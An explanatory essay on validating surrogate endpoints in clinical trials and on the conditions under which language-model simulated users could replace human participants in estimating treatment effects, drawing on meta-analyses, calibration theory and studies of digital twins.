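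Part of the explanation, familiar from Fleming and DeMets, is that a less aggressive cancer is more likely to vanish and less likely to return, whatever the drug. Buyse and colleagues add another explanation, which they consider arguably the most important. Doctors see the surrogate and act on it. A patient whose tumour hasn't vanished may get stronger treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, it improves survival more in the arm with fewer complete responses, so the difference between the arms shrinks or disappears. This can happen even if the surrogate is biologically perfect.

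Critics of the pooled analysis objected that it included only 12 trials, which compared very different treatments and mixed different types of breast cancer. These are good reasons not to conclude that complete response could never be a good surrogate in a narrower setting. Some critics also argued that the individual-level association was enough by itself, but Buyse and colleagues reject this for the reasons above.

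The same team got a better result in their second example, where they tested whether time to recurrence or death could stand in for survival in trials of HER2-targeted drugs for HER2-positive early breast cancer. Across 8 trials with 21,480 patients, the individual-level correlation was 0.90 and R²_trial was 0.85. It takes about 6 years for 20% of these patients to have a recurrence or die, and about 13 years for 20% to die, so the surrogate could roughly halve the length of a trial.

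One trial that finds an effect on a surrogate but not on the outcome isn't enough to discredit the surrogate either. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* describes simulated trials of cancer screening, in which the surrogate was the number of cancers found at an advanced stage. On average, the trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the surrogate but only a 37% chance of detecting one on cancer deaths. Because deaths are rarer, many trials will find a significant effect on a valid surrogate but no significant effect on the outcome.

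### The surrogate paradox

Trial 3 in the invented example is a case of the *surrogate paradox*. The drug improves the surrogate, raising the share of patients with clear scans from 40% to 60%. Patients with clear scans live longer on either drug. Yet the drug lowers survival from 56% to 50%.

One cause is a side effect that outweighs the benefit. If a clear scan does raise a patient's chance of survival by 40 percentage points, the 20 extra clear scans per 100 patients save 8 lives. But if a toxic effect kills 14 of those 100 patients, there are 6 more deaths overall.

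Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe two other ways the paradox can arise. The first is confounding. If stronger patients are more likely both to get a clear scan and to survive, the clear scan itself may do nothing for survival, and then a drug that clears scans but is even slightly toxic does net harm. The second is that the treatment may improve the surrogate in one group of patients when the outcome depends on another group. If a drug lowered blood pressure in many people who were unlikely to have a stroke but raised it in a few who were very likely to have one, average blood pressure could fall while strokes increased.

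A high R²_trial doesn't rule out the paradox. If a type of treatment has only small effects on the outcome, some of those effects will be harmful even when they closely track the effects on the surrogate. If the effects on both are large and beneficial, the risk is low even with a weak correlation. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues therefore estimate the risk directly from past trials, as the probability that a new trial will have ΔS > 0 and ΔT < 0.

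### How large an effect is large enough?

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, which assesses whether treatments benefit patients, has set a numerical standard for surrogates. *Informed decision‐making* (Weir and Taylor, 2022) reports that the institute counts a surrogate as highly valid if the lower end of the confidence interval for the correlation between effects is at least 0.85, which is equivalent to an R² of about 0.72. The HER2 surrogate misses this standard because the confidence interval for its R²_trial started at 0.67. *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the institute's cut-offs arbitrary, though any cut-off would probably be open to the same criticism.

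Sofeu and Rondeau (2020), in *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints*, explain two objections to relying on R²_trial. First, only a value of 1 means perfect prediction, which never happens in practice, and nobody knows how far below 1 is acceptable. Second, for any value below 1, some uncertainty about the outcome remains however many patients the new trial enrols. A trial that measures the outcome itself can keep reducing its uncertainty by enrolling more patients, as far as its budget allows.

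Burzykowski and Buyse offered a more practical measure in 2006, the *surrogate threshold effect*. It is the smallest effect on the surrogate from which researchers can predict an effect on the outcome that is reliably different from zero. They start by fitting a line through the results of past trials:

ΔT = λ₀ + λ₁ ΔS + scatter

*Using Bayesian Evidence Synthesis Methods to Incorporate Real-World Evidence* gives Daniels and Hughes's requirements for a perfect surrogate in this model. The intercept λ₀ must be zero, so that a drug with no effect on the surrogate has no effect on the outcome. The slope λ₁ must not be zero, and there must be no scatter.

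Real surrogates have scatter, and the threshold takes it into account. Suppose past trials show that the benefit to patients is on average half the effect on the surrogate, with a 95% prediction margin of 4 points either way. A new drug that improves the surrogate by 6 points has a predicted benefit of 3 points, but the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −1 to 7. For the whole range to be above zero, the drug needs

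0.5 × ΔS − 4 > 0, so ΔS > 8 points.

A drug that moved the surrogate by 12 points would pass, with a predicted benefit of 6 points and a range from 2 to 10. If no drug of its kind has ever moved the surrogate by more than 5 points, the surrogate is useless for this purpose, however high its R². In the five invented trials, the line is flat, so no effect on scans would be large enough to pass.

In practice the margin is wider if there are few past trials, or if the new drug's effect on the surrogate lies outside the range they covered. The new trial also gives only an estimate of that effect, so a small trial needs to show a larger effect. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues account for this uncertainty in a similar calculation, where the researcher picks an acceptable probability of harm, say 5%, and solves for the surrogate effect that keeps the risk below it.

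The German institute uses the threshold for surrogates whose correlation is neither clearly high nor clearly low, according to *Surrogate threshold effect based on a meta-analysis*. Under those rules, the HER2 surrogate could still support a claim about survival if the drug's effect on recurrence was large enough.

Researchers can also test the predictions themselves. In *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015) did this for multiple sclerosis, where relapses and brain lesions are possible surrogates for worsening disability. For each trial, they hid the disability result, predicted it from that trial's surrogate results and the data from all the other trials, and checked whether the real result fell inside the predicted range. This closely resembles the real task of predicting a new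 trial's unknown outcome, but a surrogate can pass simply because its predicted ranges are very wide.

### Comparing like with like

All these multi-trial methods need many finished trials. Vaccine researchers may have only one large trial, and the older single-trial methods have a flaw that more patients wouldn't fix. Prentice's surrogacy condition and the proportion explained both compare patients who had the same surrogate reading on different treatments. But the treatment has already affected that reading, so the two groups may contain different kinds of people.

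In a hypothetical trial, 100 patients get an old drug and 100 get a new one. Each group has 40 robust patients with a 90% chance of survival, 20 middling patients with a 60% chance, and 40 frail patients with a 30% chance. The old drug clears the scans of only the robust patients, while the new drug also clears those of the middling patients. Neither drug changes anyone's chance of survival, so overall survival is 60% in both groups.

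On the old drug, the patients with clear scans are all robust, and 90% of them survive. On the new drug, the group with clear scans also includes the middling patients, and 80% of the group survives. Among patients without clear scans, 40% survive on the old drug and 30% on the new one. The new drug seems to lower survival by 10 percentage points in both groups, although it has harmed no one.

In 2002 Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way round this, called *principal stratification*. They group patients by the surrogate readings they would have on *both* treatments. S(1) is the reading a patient would have on the new treatment and S(0) the reading the same patient would have on the old one. A patient belongs to the same group whichever treatment the trial assigns, so comparisons within a group are fair. Frangakis and Rubin call S a *principal surrogate* if the treatment has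 no effect on the outcome in any group whose surrogate it doesn't change. If Y = 1 means that the patient gets the disease, the requirement is

P(Y(1) = 1 | S(1) = S(0) = s) = P(Y(0) = 1 | S(1) = S(0) = s), for every value s.

The clear scan meets this requirement, because the new drug doesn't affect the survival of the robust or the frail patients. But it is a worthless surrogate, because clearing the middling patients' scans didn't help them. Gilbert and Hudgens, in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, therefore add a second requirement, which the clear scan fails: a large enough change in the surrogate must come with a change in the risk of the outcome.

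Researchers can never observe both S(1) and S(0) for the same patient, because each patient gets only one treatment. Gilbert and Hudgens show how to get around this problem for an HIV vaccine, where the surrogate is the immune response. Almost nobody on placebo has a response specific to HIV, so S(0) is effectively known for everyone. Researchers still have to predict S(1) for the placebo group, meaning the response each person *would* have had to the vaccine. To do so, they use the vaccinated group to learn how the response relates to a baseline characteristic, one that each person had before vaccination. They need to measure this characteristic in all or almost all of the people who become infected, but in only a random sample of the rest.

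The method depends on assumptions that researchers can't fully check, including that the baseline characteristic has no link with the risk of infection beyond what the immune response accounts for. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues also note that a surrogate can pass tests of this kind and still produce the paradox.

### Approval for a particular use

Regulators sort surrogates by the strength of the evidence for them. In the US health agencies' glossary, a *candidate* surrogate is one that researchers are still evaluating. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has strong biological or epidemiological support, but not enough trial data to show that an effect on it predicts a benefit to patients. It can support accelerated approval of a treatment. A *validated* surrogate has enough trial data as well, and can support regular approval without direct evidence that the treatment benefits patients.

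The classes don't correspond to particular values of R². The FDA treats complete response in breast cancer as reasonably likely to predict long-term benefit, despite the trial-level R² of 0.03. Buyse and colleagues consider this position statistically ambiguous but clinically tenable. For other surrogates, the evidence is often missing. Weir and Taylor cite a survey of 194 cancer drug authorisations that the FDA based on surrogates between 1992 and 2019. The survey found no documented correlation between the surrogate and survival for 61% of them, and a high correlation for only 5%.

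A surrogate is also validated only for a particular *context of use*, meaning an exact decision, population and kind of treatment. The HER2 surrogate is validated for HER2-targeting drugs that patients with early HER2-positive breast cancer take after surgery, but not for other kinds of drug or for advanced disease. Even within one disease, a surrogate may work better for some patients than for others, and *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* presents a method for finding the patients for whom it is strong enough.

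Different decisions need different things from the same surrogate. A regulator mainly wants to know whether a drug works at all. A health service deciding what to pay needs to know *how well* it works, and surrogates tend to overstate the benefit. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which trials with surrogate endpoints found effects 28% to 48% larger, on average, than trials that measured outcomes that matter to patients. These were different trials, so the surrogates may not account for the whole gap, but a health service that accepted such effects without adjustment would probably overpay.

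The kind of treatment matters because a drug that works differently may not follow the relation between surrogate and outcome that researchers found with older drugs, as torcetrapib showed for LDL cholesterol. In the framework Weir and Taylor describe for health services, evidence reaches the top level only if it comes from randomised trials in the same disease, at the same stage of treatment, with the same class of treatment and the same kind of comparison. *Bivariate network meta‐analysis for surrogate endpoint evaluation* uses a statistical model that lets the relation differ for each pair of treatments.

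Validation can also go out of date. In advanced colorectal cancer, the time until the cancer grew was once an almost perfect surrogate for survival, with an R²_trial of 0.98 across 10 trials with 1,744 patients. At that time, patients whose cancer had grown could be treated only with drugs based on fluorouracil, an old chemotherapy. Better treatments have since become available for such patients, so survival now depends much more on what happens after the surrogate is measured. In a later analysis of 22 trials with 16,762 patients, R²_trial was 0.46.

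## What would have to be true for a simulated user to replace a person?

A developer who wants to rely on simulated patients, like a drug company with a new surrogate endpoint, needs the proxy to predict the effect of something nobody has tried yet. Persson and colleagues, who work at Spotify, have adapted the theory of such endpoints to this problem. In their version, the treatment is a change to a product, the outcome is what people do, and the surrogate is the answer a language model gives in a person's place.

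The experimenter describes a person to the model (characteristics X, such as age and job), shows it one version of the product (W = 1 for the new version, W = 0 for the old) and records its answer, Y*. The real person's outcome is Y. The experimenter has both Y* and Y for each person in the *human sample*, but only Y* in the *simulated sample*. The experimenter wants to estimate τ, the treatment effect on people, from the simulated sample.

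### Perfect imitation

The most obvious condition is *distributional equivalence*. For every kind of person and each version of the product, the model's answers must have the same distribution as the human outcomes:

Y* has the same distribution as Y(W), given X.

If 30% of 58-year-old bus drivers would stay at home after using the chatbot and 20% would after a web search, the same percentages of simulated drivers must stay at home in each case. The developer could then analyse the simulated drivers as if they were real. To estimate only the average effect, it's enough for the simulated and real averages to match.

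Persson and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most cases. A company could train a model on records of its users, but ordinary records show how people behave with the current product, so the model has little chance to learn how a change would affect them. It has a better chance if the training data include past experiments and record which version each person saw, and if the new treatment resembles the old ones.

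Simulated users can give lifelike answers and still misestimate treatment effects. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, compared simulations by three language models with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The simulated answers' resemblance to human ones correlated only weakly with their accuracy in reproducing the treatment effects. Choosing models and prompts for realism could even make the estimated effects less accurate.

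### Correcting the answers

The alternative is to accept that the model's answers are wrong and correct them with human data. Suppose each simulated patient gives a score from 0 to 100 for how likely they are to stay at home. The developer compares these scores with what similar real patients did after using earlier products:

| Simulated score | Real patients who stayed at home |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
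| 20 | 25% |
| 30 | 30% |

This table is a simple *calibration function*, which converts a simulated answer into a predicted human outcome. In general, it is

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*, human sample].

Suppose the simulated patients all score 10 after a web search and 30 after using the new chatbot. The raw effect is 20 points. If calibration converts those scores to 20% and 30%, the calibrated effect is 10 percentage points. The model's estimates of both the level and the size of the effect can be badly wrong, as long as the calibration function captures how they're wrong. In one of Persson and colleagues' computer-generated examples, the raw effect averaged 0.75 when the true effect was 0.30, and calibration brought the average to within 0.001 of the true effect.

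Calibration gives the right effect under two conditions. *Surrogacy* is the condition that Prentice set for drug trials, with the model's answer as the surrogate and the person's characteristics also known:

Y ⊥ W | X, Y*

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In the example, surrogacy requires that any two chatbots that score 30 leave the same share of real patients at home. Suppose one of them speaks in a soothing voice, but the simulated patients only read transcripts. Both chatbots might score 30, but surrogacy fails if 40% of real patients stay at home after hearing the voice and a different share stay at home after using the other chatbot.

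*Comparability* requires the relation between simulated answers and human outcomes to be the same where the developer learned it and where the developer uses it. If P records which of the two samples a person belongs to, the condition is

Y ⊥ P | X, Y*

A table built from data on patients with good insurance may not work for patients who would have to pay for the ambulance. The samples' scores must also overlap. The table above stops at 30, so we can't use it to predict results for a chatbot that scores 60.

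If both conditions hold, the treatment effect is the difference between the average calibrated answers in the two arms of the simulation:

τ = E[μ(X, Y*) | simulated, W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | simulated, W = 0]

The proof has four steps.

1. In a randomised human experiment, the people who get the new version are typical of everyone, so their average outcome is E[Y(1)].
2. Sort these people into cells, so that everyone in a cell has the same characteristics and the same simulated answer. Their overall average is the average of the cell averages, weighted by the number of people in each cell.
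3. By surrogacy, a cell's average doesn't depend on which version people used, so it equals μ(X, Y*).
4. By comparability, μ also gives the right averages for the simulated sample. The cells have the same weights there, because the developer uses the same model, prompt and mix of characteristics. Averaging μ over the simulated new-version arm therefore gives E[Y(1)]. The same argument for the old version gives E[Y(0)], and subtracting gives τ.

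If the human sample already includes people who used the new version, the developer can measure its effect directly and doesn't need a simulation. The formula saves work only if the calibration function comes from other versions, and then surrogacy has to hold for a version no one has used.

### Why one answer per person isn't enough

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same simulated patient may score 10 on one run and 45 on the next. These random errors cancel out in an average over many patients, but they distort the calibration. They make the scores seem less related to human behaviour than they really are, so the calibration function comes out too flat and turns a large difference in scores into a small predicted difference in behaviour.

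Persson and colleagues calculate how much the effect shrinks when the calibration function is a straight line. With enough data, the calibrated estimate settles at R × τ instead of τ, where

R = V / (V + s/K).

V is the variance in the model's long-run average answer among people with the same characteristics. These people differ only in which version they used, so V measures how strongly the model responds to the version. The random noise in a single answer has variance s, and K is the number of answers the developer averages for each person. With V = 1 and s = 4, a true effect of 10 points shrinks as follows:

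| Answers per person (K) | R | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 1 / (1 + 0.4) = 0.71 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 1 / (1 + 0.04) = 0.96 | 9.6 points |

Persson and colleagues suggest that 5 to 10 answers per person already help a lot. That may be enough when each answer is a score or a forecast, but a yes-or-no decision is much noisier. In a perfect simulation of the chest-pain experiment, 30% of simulated patients would stay at home after using the chatbot and 20% after a web search, just like the real patients. If the patients all have the same characteristics and half are in each arm, V is 0.0025 and s is 0.185. The calibrated effect is then 0.13 percentage points with one answer per patient and 5.7 with a hundred, instead of 10.

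In this case the raw simulation was right and calibration made it inaccurate, because a single simulated yes or no barely helps predict what the matching real patient will do. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, describe the same difference between realistic answers and useful ones. Shuffling the simulated answers among the people in each arm would leave the distribution and the treatment effect unchanged, but the answers would no longer help predict how any particular person would respond. Answers that are consistently too high can still be useful if they rank people correctly, because human data can be used to correct the shared error.

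Developers can also reduce the noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its answers are. At zero, the model always gives its most likely answer. But if 30% of patients stay at home in one arm and 20% in the other, the most likely answer in both arms is to go to hospital, so the simulation shows no difference between them.

Averaging more answers reduces only random noise. If the model's long-run average is wrong about a new chatbot, averaging a hundred answers per patient will only bring the developer's estimate closer to that wrong average.

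### What past experiments can check

With human data on past treatments, a developer can test whether surrogacy is false. The developer fits the calibration function on part of the data, applies it to the rest and calculates the average error in each arm. If surrogacy holds, then

average of [Y − μ(X, Y*)] ≈ 0 in each arm.

Suppose that in the chatbot arm, 6 percentage points more patients stay at home than predicted, and in the search arm, 6 points fewer do. If chance can't explain errors this large, either surrogacy has failed or the developer has fitted the calibration function badly. As with Prentice's conditions, passing the test doesn't prove surrogacy.

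A more serious limitation is that the test covers only treatments people have already used. For example, ten earlier chatbots might all forget the user after each conversation, and the simulated scores might predict what real patients do after using each of them. An eleventh chatbot might remember every conversation, and over several months patients might come to trust it like a family doctor. The simulated patients would meet it for the first time in every test and give it the same score as the tenth. Analyzing the first ten chatbots could not have exposed this problem, because none of them had a memory.

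Persson and colleagues illustrate the point with computer-generated data. They calibrated on two old treatments and applied the result to a new one, whose effect partly bypassed the simulated answer. The new treatment's true effect was 0.72, and the estimate was 0.14 too low. The demonstration isn't very clean, because the estimate for the old treatments was also wrong, by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30. But the argument doesn't depend on these numbers.

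For comparability, they offer a limit on how much harm poor overlap can do. They measure the mismatch between the human and simulated samples in each arm by the *total variation distance*, TV. It is 0 if the two samples have the same mix of characteristics and answers, and 1 if they have nothing in common. If outcomes always lie between −B and B, the mismatch can change the estimated effect by at most

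2B × (TV₀ + TV₁).

This limit is very conservative. For a yes-or-no outcome, B is 1, so a mismatch of 0.05 in each arm allows an error of up to 0.2, or 20 percentage points, which is twice the effect in the chest-pain experiment. The limit applies only if the calibration function still holds. If real patients have started to respond differently to the same advice, the error can be larger.

### A test on 417 headline experiments

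Persson and colleagues tried their method on the archive of the website Upworthy, which ran 32,487 headline experiments between 2013 and 2015. In each, the site randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. They picked 417 experiments in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. Real visitors' click rate was 0.116 percentage points lower for the question headlines.

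The language model, GPT-4o mini, predicted the click rate for each headline ten times rather than playing individual visitors, and the researchers averaged the predictions. They calibrated these averages in three ways, using a straight line, random forests or boosted trees. The last two combine many decision trees and can follow a curved relation. For each method, the researchers fitted the calibration function on four-fifths of the experiments and applied it to the rest.

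| Method | Effect of a question, in percentage points | Share of the human effect | Difference from the human effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% | |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | Significant (t = 2.7) |
| Straight line | −0.056 | 48% | Significant (t = 2.3) |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | Not significant (t = 1.4) |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | Not significant (t = 1.2) |

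The best estimate from the tree methods still missed about a third of the effect. These methods close the gap, as the paper's summary puts it, only in the sense that chance could explain the remaining difference. Some of the improvement may not come from the language model, because the calibration also used the length of each headline. If questions tend to be shorter or longer than other headlines, length alone could reveal part of their effect.

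The model may have underestimated how much questions put readers off, which would explain the weak raw result more simply than random noise, the explanation Persson and colleagues give. By their formula, noise flattens the calibration function, but it should largely cancel out of a raw average over 417 experiments.

They also split the experiments by date, calibrating on the earlier 80% and checking on the later 20%. The straight line failed the falsification test, while both tree methods passed. The overlap limit was useless here because it allowed an error of 330 percentage points, and two effects on a click rate can't differ by more than 200. The actual error was at most 0.013 points.

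Simulating responses to headlines had three advantages that the developer of a health chatbot lacks: the model received the same words the visitors read, the outcome was a click moments later, and the researchers had thousands of similar experiments for comparison.

### Using the answers without correction

Many researchers skip calibration and treat simulated answers as human data. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) works out the conditions under which this would be valid, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* applies them to behavioural experiments.

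One condition is *no training leakage*. If a model was trained on the results of the experiments that researchers use to check it, its success may reflect memorisation, and it may do much worse on a new experiment. Ludwig and his co-authors gave GPT-4o the first half of each of 10,000 descriptions of bills in the US Congress and asked it to complete them. It reproduced 344 exactly. When they told it to ignore anything after the date of the bill, it still reproduced 330, so instructions are a poor remedy. Persson and colleagues gave their model the first four words of each of 300 Upworthy headlines in a similar test, and found little sign that it had memorised them. It's safer to check a model against experiments that took place after its training, or whose results nobody has published.

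The other condition is that replacing human answers with simulated ones must not change the averages that define the result. Even a small share of errors can change them if the errors are related to what the researcher is studying. *This human study* cites a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the estimate based on its labels was off by roughly 30%.

For a treatment effect, the danger is an error that differs between the arms. The same paper gives a model by Perkowski that separates the sources of error:

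simulated outcome = human outcome + bias for this person + bias for this version + noise

The bias for a person cancels out because the same simulated person appears in both arms, but the bias for the version cancels out only if it is equal in both. That is why Simulation B of the chest-pain experiment got the effect right despite large errors, while Simulation A, with smaller errors in opposite directions, missed it. A developer who compares a chatbot with a web search has little reason to expect equal errors. For example, simulated users might act reassured more readily after reading a fluent paragraph than after reading a page of links.

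Ludwig and colleagues also prove that a model's answers are safe to use uncorrected in *any* study only if the model reproduces the human measurement everywhere, without error. To see how much errors matter in practice, they had five models label financial news as good or bad for a company, using nine prompts each. The estimated relation between the news and later share prices varied in size and even direction with the model and prompt. They conclude that simulated subjects can "amplify, rather than fully replace" human ones. *This human study* adds that a researcher who could be sure the averages were unchanged would no longer need the simulation.

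### A prediction made outside the person

Persson and colleagues describe surrogacy by saying that the simulated answer "fully mediates" the treatment's effect on the person. A surrogate in medicine can do this. For example, a drug can prevent a stroke by lowering a patient's blood pressure, which a doctor can measure. But a simulated bus driver's answer can't cause a real driver to stay home, because the chatbot's advice affects the two separately. The simulated answer can help predict the advice's effect on the real driver without being part of what causes it.

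According to the National Academies, Thomas Fleming's rule is that a biomarker used as a surrogate must lie on the causal pathway of the disease. Biomarkers off that pathway can still help doctors diagnose a disease or predict its course. Applied strictly, the rule would disqualify every simulated user, which seems too strict because a forecast can be reliable without causing what it predicts. But simulated users lack two advantages of a biomarker on the causal pathway.

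One requirement is a reason to expect the relation between a simulated user's results and real people's results to last. Researchers had such a reason when they used viral load to stand in for disease progression in HIV. For a simulated user, the evidence is almost entirely its record with past treatments.

The other advantage is that measurements in treated patients can reveal unexpected effects, such as torcetrapib's on blood pressure and hormones. In a simulation no person has used the chatbot, so an effect appears only if the model playing the user can predict it from the text or the designer has written it into the script.

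*Surrogate end points in clinical trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes four ways in which surrogates fail, and each has a counterpart in simulated users. Just as paracetamol can lower a fever without curing the pneumonia, a developer can rewrite a chatbot's instructions until every simulated patient agrees to go to hospital, without changing what any real patient does.

The real outcome may also have several causes. A bus driver with chest pain might stay home because the chatbot reassured him, because he can't afford to lose a day's pay, or because his father died in that hospital. Clearer advice removes only the false reassurance. If the simulated driver acts on advice alone, the test will overstate how much clearer advice helps.

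A chatbot can also help in ways that the simulation leaves out. The driver may show the conversation to his wife, who puts him in the car. A simulation without her will make the chatbot look less useful than it is.

Side effects are the biggest worry in a test for harm. A tired patient stops reading before the warning at the end of a long reply, but a model simulating that patient processes every word. A lonely person talks to a chatbot every night and gradually stops calling friends. Someone who has had twenty good answers may not check the twenty-first, which is wrong. A simulated user can write that it's exhausted or that it trusts the chatbot completely without having lost any sleep or had twenty good answers.

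*This human study* notes that some researchers consider simulated respondents' lack of fatigue an advantage because it allows longer questionnaires. In a safety test, however, it leaves out the harm that happens when people get tired. Designers can script fatigue, for instance by making 20% of simulated patients stop reading after the third paragraph, but they need a study of real patients to know how many stop there.

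### Harms that take months

Dependence on a chatbot, or withdrawal from friends, may take months to develop. Researchers already use short-term results to predict long-term ones in experiments with people. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, the *surrogate index*. Researchers use existing data to learn how short-term behaviour relates to the long-term outcome, then apply that relation to an experiment's short-term results.

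Simulation adds a step. Persson and colleagues point out that the simulated answer must stand in for short-term behaviour, which must in turn stand in for the long-term outcome. Each step must meet its own surrogacy and comparability conditions.

Simulated effects can match short-term human effects fairly well and still be a poor guide to long-term ones, even when short-term effects are a fairly good proxy for long-term effects. Suppose that, across many past experiments, simulated effects have a correlation of 0.7 with short-term human effects, and short-term effects have a correlation of 0.7 with long-term ones. The correlation between simulated and long-term effects could then be anything from −0.02 to 1. If simulated effects predict long-term effects only through short-term effects, the correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is an R² of 0.24.

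The chain can also break when the treatment changes the proxy mainly in one group of people, but the proxy affects the outcome mainly in another. This is one cause of the surrogate paradox. For example, a new version of an AI companion might make sociable users chat much more in the first week, with no lasting harm. Isolated users might chat only slightly more, but become more isolated as a result. Even if a simulation predicted the average increase in chatting perfectly, and heavy chatting were harmful on average, the developer would still get the long-term effect wrong.

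It's also unclear whether relying on a chatbot starts to do harm after a week or after a year. Similarly, *Innovations in Pediatric Therapeutics Development*, a paper on testing medicines in children, notes that researchers often don't know how large a change in a biomarker must be, or how long it must last, to make a meaningful difference to patients.

People also change how they use a product. In an example from Chou and colleagues, people use a coding assistant for routine debugging during a two-week experiment, then start giving it much larger jobs after launch. Researchers can adjust for tasks that become more or less common, but they can't estimate the effect on tasks that no one attempted during the experiment. Some users get better at writing prompts, while others have a bad first experience and never return, even after the product improves.

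That paper has contributors from Netflix, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they disagree about whether simulated evidence can replace live experiments. For slow harms, the whole chain can't be checked quickly. To find out whether a simulation can predict harm after a year, a developer needs at least one set of experiments that followed real users for a year.

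## How closely do simulated respondents match people in surveys and experiments?

Surveys and experiments are the easiest places to check a simulation against people, because the human answers already exist. Researchers have checked averages more often than treatment effects, but the developer of the health chatbot mainly needs treatment effects.

### Algorithmic fidelity

In 2023 the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues proposed the first standard for simulated respondents. They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, short descriptions of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and had it answer as each of them. They defined *algorithmic fidelity* as how accurately the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model mirror those in different human groups. They set four criteria:

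- *Social science Turing test*: people can't tell the generated answers from human ones.
- *Backward continuity*: a reader can infer key facts about the person in the prompt from the answers.
- *Forward continuity*: the answers follow naturally from the description in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence*: background, attitudes and behaviour are related to one another as they are in human data.

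GPT-3 did well, even at predicting votes in the 2020 presidential election, which took place after its training data ended. But a stereotype could pass the first three criteria. A simulated conservative that always gave the most typically conservative answer would sound human, be easy to recognise as conservative and stay in character. It would fail only on pattern correspondence, because real conservatives often disagree with each other. None of the criteria concerns treatment effects.

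In 2023, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues showed that language models' answers match the opinions of some demographic groups better than others, so a model isn't a neutral starting point for simulating everyone. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play survey respondents and rate their feelings toward social and political groups. Its answers varied too little between respondents, and they changed with the wording of the prompt and the date of the test.

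Some simulations have since become more stable. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) describes a study in which Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with human participants and three language models. The simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results, but they did not reproduce the human results as well. A developer who reruns a simulation and gets the same answer has therefore learned little about its accuracy.

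### Copies of particular people

A *digital twin* is a simulated respondent built to copy one real person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the most detailed twins so far. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered questionnaires, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. They repeated these measures two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own responses were.

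In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 plays the participants. On 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes and circumstances, the results were as follows:

| Source of the predicted answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, given to everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin built from demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% |
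| Twin built from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model only demographics was barely more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Giving it both interview and survey answers closed two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, so these twins matched individuals to a useful degree. Part of their success came from questions close to what participants had already talked about. Participants had stated the answer to about one question in ten in their interviews, and the model had a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, if a participant said they were a full-time student, they probably didn't have a supervisor at work.

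The extra information didn't help with the economic games, in which participants chose how much money to keep, share or risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for twins built from demographics and 0.29 for twins built from the most information. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own second choices differed from their first by 0.21. The twins' choices were closer than people's to those that would earn the most money. These results are a bad sign for harm evaluations, where the outcome is often an action, such as calling an ambulance.

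In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office workers about how they work, built a simulated version of each, and asked both the workers and the simulations to evaluate ideas for new AI tools. The simulations' evaluations had roughly the same distribution as the workers' own, but individual simulations did not match the people they were based on.

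In 2025, Marcel Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, an existing language model that they had trained further on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of individual new participants better than specialised psychological models did. But before predicting a choice, Centaur saw what the same person had chosen earlier in the experiment. Few chatbot tests could provide such a record, and none exists yet for a chatbot that hasn't been released.

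### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence that language models can predict *treatment effects* comes from a study by Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues, first released in 2024 and published in *Nature* by 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and about 105,000 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate how people would respond to the material in each experimental condition. In the 2024 version, the correlation between simulated and actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as the correlation for human forecasters' predictions.

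In medicine, this would be called a trial-level association. Its R² of about 0.72 falls short of the German standard for a highly valid surrogate. The result is impressive, but it covers a narrow context of use. People in a typical survey experiment read something short and answer questions about it straight away, so the result doesn't cover consulting a chatbot for months or deciding whether to go to hospital.

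A correlation also doesn't measure whether the simulated effects are the right size. If a simulation made every effect five times too large, the correlation would still be 0.85. Park and colleagues ran five experiments with both their participants and the twins. For the twins built from the richest data, simulated and human effects had a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. For twins built from demographics, they were 8.2 times too large. The correlation of 0.92 is also uncertain because it comes from only five experiments. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.99.

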